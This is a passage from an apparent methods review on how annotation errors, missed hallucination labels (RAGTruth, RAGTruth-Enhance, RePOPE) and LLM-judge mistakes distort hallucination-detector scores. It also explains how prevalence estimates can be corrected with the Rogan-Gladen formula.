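Agreement tends to be high when raters can look up a definite answer. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, two people checked 300 medical references and agreed on 286. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, raters decided whether an AI system's prescription warnings were hallucinations, such as a warning about a drug interaction that didn't appear in the package insert. By contrast, two reviewers in *Prompt Architecture as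 a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* rated the overall quality of clinical reports, which leaves much more to personal judgement.

| What the raters judged | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy of medical references | 0.91 |
| Hallucinations in diagnostic responses | 0.91 |
| Hallucinated prescription warnings, in two versions of the system | 0.86 and 0.81 |
| Accuracy of legal summaries, with three labels | 0.66 |
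| Quality of clinical reports, weighted by size of disagreement | 0.35 |

The studies differ in prevalence and number of labels, so small differences between these kappas mean little. But the range is wide enough to show that a check by two experts can provide very different levels of evidence.

Agreement also depends on what researchers do with questions that experts can't answer. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts wrote reference answers to 500 questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. They agreed on 326, and an adjudicator settled another 143. The researchers excluded the remaining 31, nearly all because both experts had declined to answer. Excluding them was reasonable, since a question without a dependable answer can't be used to score a model. But a model's accuracy on the other 469 doesn't show how it would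 handle questions that both experts declined to answer.

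## How missed hallucinations and wrong labels change detector scores

Suppose a detector flags 100 answers and 90 of them contain hallucinations. If the dataset's annotators marked only 36 of those 90, the detector's measured precision is 36%, because its other 54 correct flags count as false alarms.

Missed hallucinations can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose the dataset contains 120 hallucinated answers, of which annotators marked 48. A second detector flags only 30 answers, all correctly. Because the errors it flags are obvious, annotators had marked 27 of the 30. The table compares the two detectors. F1, used earlier for spans, here compares the flagged answers with the hallucinated ones.

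| | Thorough detector | Timid detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers flagged | 100 | 30 |
| True precision | 90% | 100% |
| True recall | 75% | 25% |
| True F1 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Measured precision | 36% | 90% |
| Measured recall | 75% | 56% |
| Measured F1 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The reversal depends on which hallucinations the annotators missed. If they had missed them at random, they would have marked about 12 of the 30 answers the timid detector flagged, and its measured F1 would be 0.31. Random omissions reduce every detector's precision by the same factor, so dividing the measured 36% by the share of hallucinations that annotators marked (40%) would recover the true 90%. But annotators tend to miss subtle errors, so the scores of detectors that find subtle errors fall the most.

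### RAGTruth and its missing labels

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most widely used datasets for hallucination detection. It contains 17,790 answers from six language models, which were each given the same 2,965 tasks with source material. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, described restaurants and bars from business data and reviews, or summarised news articles. The dataset measures faithfulness to the source, so a true detail that the source doesn't mention counts as a hallucination. Annotators gave such details an extra mark so that other researchers could treat them differently.

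Annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field. They saw the source and all six answers on one page and marked the hallucinated spans. Two people labelled each answer independently, and their agreement was 91.8% on answers and 78.8% on spans. Answers got a third review if the two sets of labels differed considerably. Under the final labels, 43.1% of answers contained hallucinations, ranging from about 30% for questions and summaries to 68.6% for business descriptions.

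This was careful work by the field's standards, but later annotators found far more hallucinations. Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus*, usually written RAGTruth++, is a new set of labels for 408 of the question-answering and summarisation examples. Two annotators reviewed them independently, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, then relabelled 2,675 answers covering all three tasks and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. A language model first judged each answer and disagreed with the original label on 1,546 of them, or 58%. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these 1,546 answers and settled nearly all their differences by discussion. The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucination cases and 3.1 times as many spans, and 676 answers that had no marked span now have at least one.

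Some of the additions are plainly errors. One source reported that an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), and the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another source named a plaintiff "Joe Doe", which the model changed to "John Doe". Other additions are closer to overstatement. One source described a country as the easiest place from which to enter another, and the model called it a "common route".

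The researchers left the other 1,129 answers unchanged. They checked a random 70 of them and found the labels more than 98% accurate, so at most one was wrong. With one error in 70, the 95% interval for the error rate extends to about 8%. Up to about 90 of the unreviewed answers could therefore have wrong labels.

### How two annotators can agree and both miss errors

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 34.9% of the answers in RAGTruth's test portion, the part Yu and colleagues relabelled, were originally labelled as containing hallucinations. Multiplying that share by 1.68 gives about 59%. If the new labels are right, the original ones missed about four in ten hallucinated answers.

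Two annotators can agree on 91.8% of answers even if each misses many hallucinations. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and each annotator flags 350 of them and no sound answers. If 309 of the answers they flag are the same, they agree on 918 of the 1,000 answers, although each has missed 250 hallucinated ones.

| | B flags | B clears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flags | 309 | 41 |
| A clears | 41 | 609 |

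The two annotators agree on 918 answers and disagree on 82, with a kappa of 0.82. But 209 of the 609 answers that both marked as free of hallucinations do contain them. A third reviewer who checks only the disagreements will miss all 209.

In this example, the annotators mostly miss the same hallucinations. If each had missed 42% of them for unrelated reasons, they would have agreed on only about 71% of answers. High agreement therefore makes it unlikely that RAGTruth's annotators missed many hallucinations through separate lapses of attention, but they could still have missed the same ones. Both annotators read "100 passengers and 5 crew" next to a source containing the same numbers, and both could easily have overlooked it.

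### Other explanations for the extra hallucinations

The later annotators may have applied stricter rules, divided errors into more spans or accepted too many of a language model's objections. Each probably accounts for part of the increase.

Yu and colleagues added 3,540 spans and sorted them by type. Stricter rules are a poor explanation for the added spans that mark wrong names and numbers, because the original guidelines already listed misspelled names and incorrect numbers as evident conflicts with the source.

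| Type of added span | Spans | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalisation that the source doesn't support | 1,367 | 39% |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25% |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 18% |
| Prior knowledge replacing what the source says | 286 | 8% |
| Other | 366 | 10% |

Numerical and logical errors, together with intrusions of prior knowledge, make up 1,186 spans, about a third of the total. If the reviewers deleted few spans, the growth in the total implies that the original annotators marked about 1,700 in these answers. Even if only those 1,186 additions were genuine, the original annotators would have missed about 40% of the spans they should have marked.

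Generalisations and inferences leave more room for judgment. The original guidelines covered them under headings for subtle conflicts and subtle additions, but annotators still had to decide how far an answer could depart from the source's wording. A team looking for every overstatement will set that limit differently from people reading six answers on a page.

Splitting spans more finely increases their number without adding hallucinated answers. The number of spans grew 3.1-fold and the number of hallucinated answers 1.68-fold, so the average hallucinated answer has nearly twice as many marked spans as before. Some of the added spans mark errors the first annotators overlooked, and some may be pieces of a longer span. Of the 1,546 answers whose labels changed, 870 already had a marked span, which is over 90% of the answers that originally had one. Such widespread changes suggest that the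 two teams marked text differently, as well as noticing different errors.

The tenfold increase in RAGTruth++ shouldn't be applied to the whole of RAGTruth. The 408 answers in RAGTruth++ originally averaged 0.21 marked spans each, compared with 0.43 for all of RAGTruth's questions and summaries. This unusually low starting count made the increase look larger.

The language model's influence on RAGTruth-Enhance is harder to assess. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 both as the number of answers the model disputed and as the number whose labels changed. If both figures are right, the reviewers changed the label of every answer they checked. They knew that a model had disputed all of these answers, which may have encouraged them to find something wrong.

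Language models also raise many false alarms on this kind of text. *LEMON* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B with RAGTruth's labelling instructions to mark answers from three more models. In a check of the results, over-flagging was the main error and clear missed hallucinations were rare. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* used the same Qwen model and two others to judge 916 answers that a detector had flagged, 176 of which RAGTruth had labelled clean.

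| Judge | "Clean" answers judged hallucinated |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97.7% |

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* acknowledges that these figures can't show whether the labels or the judges are wrong. The 176 answers were also more suspect than most, since a detector had already flagged them. But the judges agreed poorly with one another (kappas between 0.07 and 0.48), so missing labels can't be the whole explanation. A reviewer working from such a model's objections would need to reject many of them.

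It is also a mistake to dismiss a model's flags because they conflict with the original labels. The medical judge's precision appeared to be 2% against unanimous first-pass labels but was 90% after adjudication. There is strong evidence that RAGTruth's annotators missed many real hallucinations, but the factor of 1.68 is much less certain. As with the medical adjudicators, including some undisputed answers would have shown how readily the reviewers found fault.

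### Detector scores on the new labels

Yu and colleagues used RAGTruth-Enhance to test their own detector, RT4CHART, which splits an answer into claims and has a language model compare each claim with the source. They also tested LettuceDetect, a smaller model trained to mark hallucinated spans, and a commercial detector from Vectara.

The number of answers each detector flagged can be estimated from its scores. The original labels marked only about 930 of the 2,675 answers as containing hallucinations, which limits the precision a detector could have achieved against those labels.

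| Detector | Precision, new labels | Recall, new labels | F1, new labels | Answers flagged | Highest possible precision, original labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT4CHART | 78% | 92% | 0.85 | about 1,850 | 51% |
| Vectara | 89% | 61% | 0.72 | about 1,070 | 88% |
| LettuceDetect | 91% | 55% | 0.68 | about 940 | 99% |

Even if RT4CHART had found every answer marked in the original labels, nearly half of its flags would have counted as false alarms. LettuceDetect flagged about as many answers as the original annotators did, so its precision against those labels could have been close to 100%. Which detector scores higher could therefore depend on which labels are used.

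RT4CHART's lead on the new labels may also be inflated, because a language model selected which labels to review and RT4CHART relies on a language model for its verdicts. If both models flag the same harmless phrases and the reviewers accept those flags, the new labels count RT4CHART's false alarms as correct detections.

A different team labelled RAGTruth++, which makes it a useful comparison. RT4CHART's precision was 85% on RAGTruth++ and its recall was 72%. On the same two tasks in RAGTruth-Enhance, its precision was lower, at 67% to 74%, and its recall was higher, at 83% to 89%. We would expect this pattern if the RAGTruth++ annotators counted even more answers as hallucinated than Yu and colleagues did. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it doesn't suggest that RAGTruth-Enhance has the stricter labels. RT4CHART had the highest F1 on both sets, which makes its lead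 more believable.

### Errors that a judge shares with the labels

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* tests the effect of label errors directly. Its TRIVIA+ dataset comes with majority-vote labels, which the researchers treat as clean, and four versions with errors:

- For the LLM labels, a language model decided whether the source supported each answer.
- For "dissenting worker" labels, the researchers picked annotators at random and restored every label on which they had disagreed with the final one. This imitates a project with a few poorly trained annotators.
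- For "dissenting label" labels, they replaced randomly chosen final labels with a dissenting annotator's label, which imitates weak quality control.
- For random flips, they reversed labels without regard to the answer.

The researchers set the noise level at 15%, which is too low for the LLM labels. They report that those labels are 74.9% accurate, so about 25% of them were wrong.

They then scored several detectors on each version. The zero-shot judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, and the few-shot judge uses the same prompt plus three examples of earlier mistakes. SelfCheckGPT checks an answer against other answers generated for the same question. The fine-tuned detector is a small Mistral model trained on clean labels. The table gives each detector's F1.

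| Labels used for scoring | Zero-shot judge | Few-shot judge | SelfCheckGPT | Fine-tuned model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.675 | 0.663 |
| LLM | not scored | 0.929 | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.678 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting label | 0.651 | 0.636 | 0.644 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.611 | 0.620 |

The few-shot judge appears excellent on the LLM labels and mediocre on all the others. The LLM labels are almost certainly the zero-shot judge's own, because that judge has no score on them and its accuracy on the clean labels is also exactly 74.9%. The few-shot judge is nearly the same as the zero-shot one, so its score on the LLM labels mostly measures how often a model agrees with itself.

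The few-shot judge was right on 73.8% of answers and matched the LLM labels on 93.0%. The published accuracies imply that the judge and the labels were both wrong on about 22% of answers, so scoring against the labels counted about 85% of the judge's mistakes as correct. If the judge's mistakes had been unrelated to those in the labels, the two would have matched on only about 62% of answers.

The LLM labels have an F1 of 0.694 against the clean labels. F1 stays the same when labels and predictions are swapped, so a detector that matched the clean labels exactly would also score 0.694 on the LLM labels, far below the few-shot judge's 0.929. Anyone choosing between the two by their scores on the LLM labels would pick the few-shot judge over the perfect detector.

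F1 rose partly because the language model flagged more answers as hallucinations, about 47% compared with 35% in the clean labels. F1 tends to rise when a larger share of answers is labelled this way. The fine-tuned model's F1 rose from 0.663 to 0.708 on the LLM labels even though its accuracy fell from 72.7% to 68.5%.

Random flips have the opposite effect because they are unrelated to the detector's mistakes. A flipped label makes a correct prediction look wrong and a wrong prediction look correct. Most predictions are correct, so random flips lower the apparent accuracy. With 15% of labels flipped, 15% of the few-shot judge's correct predictions should be marked wrong and 15% of its wrong ones marked correct, which would lower its accuracy from 73.8% to 66.7%. The measured figure was 65.6%.

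Flipped labels also shrink the differences between detectors. A perfect detector would appear 85% accurate, while one that guessed by coin toss would stay at 50%. The zero-shot judge had the highest F1 in the table on clean labels and the fine-tuned model had the lowest, but they swapped places on flipped labels. The gaps are all small enough that chance could explain either order.

Human errors fall between these extremes. Annotators tend to disagree about difficult answers, which detectors also get wrong, so losses and gains partly cancel. Scores with the dissenting-worker labels were similar to those with clean labels, but the dissenting-label version lowered F1 by 0.03 to 0.06. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* describes both sets of scores as similar to the clean ones.

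Wrong labels in the training data lowered scores less than wrong labels in the test data. When the researchers trained the Mistral model on each noisy version of the training data and scored it on clean labels, its F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. The score of the few-shot judge, which uses only three labelled examples, hardly changed.

### Relabelling an image benchmark

Label errors have also changed the ranking of models. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) found this in *RePOPE* when they relabelled POPE, a benchmark that asks models whether a particular object is in an image. A model hallucinates if it answers "yes" when the object isn't there. POPE's answer key comes from the labels in MSCOCO, an older collection of photographs.

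Two people examined the 500 images and agreed on a label for each question. Of the questions originally answered "yes", 9.3% had wrong labels and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those originally answered "no". The MSCOCO annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had missed people in the background. One ambiguous case was whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models.

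| Model | Original rank | Original F1 | New rank | New F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 | 90.1% | 10 | 91.3% |
| Ovis2-4B | 3 | 89.9% | 1 | 94.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 4 | 89.7% | 12 | 91.1% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 | 88.7% | 2 | 94.1% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 | 87.4% | 4 | 92.9% |

The original labels favoured models that readily answered "yes". Across the benchmark's three versions, InternVL2.5-78B wrongly answered "no" an average of 254 times under the original labels and 78 times under the new ones. InternVL2.5-26B answered "no" less often, so relabelling removed fewer of these errors, and its average fell from 98 to 12. The 26B model still wrongly answered "yes" about 215 times on average, compared with 60 for the 78B model.

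The old labels also hid hallucinations, because when MSCOCO wrongly listed an object as present, a model that reported the object was marked correct. On the version of POPE whose absent objects were chosen at random, InternVL2.5-26B's count of invented objects rose from 60 to 111 after relabelling, and the 78B model's rose from 12 to 33.

Wrong labels only partly explain the new ranking. Neuhaus and Hein removed more "yes" questions for ambiguity than they corrected, and they don't report rankings with only the corrections applied. The original top ten were also within 1.3 percentage points of one another, so small changes could reorder them. *RePOPE* doesn't report how often the two labellers agreed before reaching a joint decision, but readers can check disputed objects against the photographs.

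### Correcting a measured hallucination rate

If researchers know how often an annotator or judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the hallucination rate without relabelling every answer. The formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, rearranges the earlier equation for an annotator's flag rate:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (recall − false-flag rate)

Suppose a judge flags 20% of answers, finds 60% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers. The corrected hallucination rate is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or about 27%. Of 1,000 answers, about 273 would be hallucinations. The judge would find 164 of them and wrongly flag 36 sound answers, which gives the observed 200 flags.

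Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for LLM judges and show that the raw rate can be too high or too low. For the judge above, the raw rate is too high when fewer than about 11% of answers are hallucinated, because false flags then outnumber missed hallucinations, and too low when more than that are.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the assumed error rates. All the rows below start from the same flag rate of 20%.

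| Recall | False-flag rate | Corrected hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 5% | 20% |
| 60% | 5% | 27% |
| 40% | 5% | 43% |
| 60% | 0% | 33% |
| 60% | 10% | 20% |

Researchers can estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a smaller group of answers with both the judge's labels and trusted ones. Estimating these rates adds uncertainty to the corrected hallucination rate. Suppose the judge labels 20% of 1,000 answers as hallucinated, and the calibration set contains 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers. The method used by Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about 18% to 36% for the corrected rate. The interval for the uncorrected rate is narrower, about 18% to 23%, but it ignores the judge's mistakes.

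*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when recall is only slightly higher than the false-flag rate. If recall is 20% and the false-flag rate is 5%, an increase of one percentage point in the flag rate raises the corrected rate by nearly seven points.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar problem with a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. The judge found only about a fifth of the known patterns of error. If such a judge flagged a tenth of the agents' turns, the true error rate could be 29% to 56%, even with no false flags. This range is only a rough illustration, because the researchers measured recall over patterns of error, not individual turns. When the judge flagged nothing, the formula gave an error rate of zero, although the judge could have missed most of the errors.

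With one label per answer, we can calculate the flag rate but neither of the error rates in the formula. A high kappa with a second annotator can't replace a measurement of recall either, since the two annotators in the RAGTruth illustration each missed 42% of the hallucinations.

Error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a calibration set requires the judge to be equally accurate for both models. If a judge finds most errors in short answers but few in long ones, a correction calibrated on short answers would be too small for a model that writes long answers.

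The trusted labels in the calibration set also have to be right. Suppose 59% of answers are hallucinated, as the RAGTruth-Enhance labels imply, and a perfect judge flags exactly those. If researchers calibrate the judge on the original labels, which mark only 35%, it will appear to find every hallucination but wrongly flag 37% of sound answers. The formula will then lower the judge's accurate rate of 59% to 35%.
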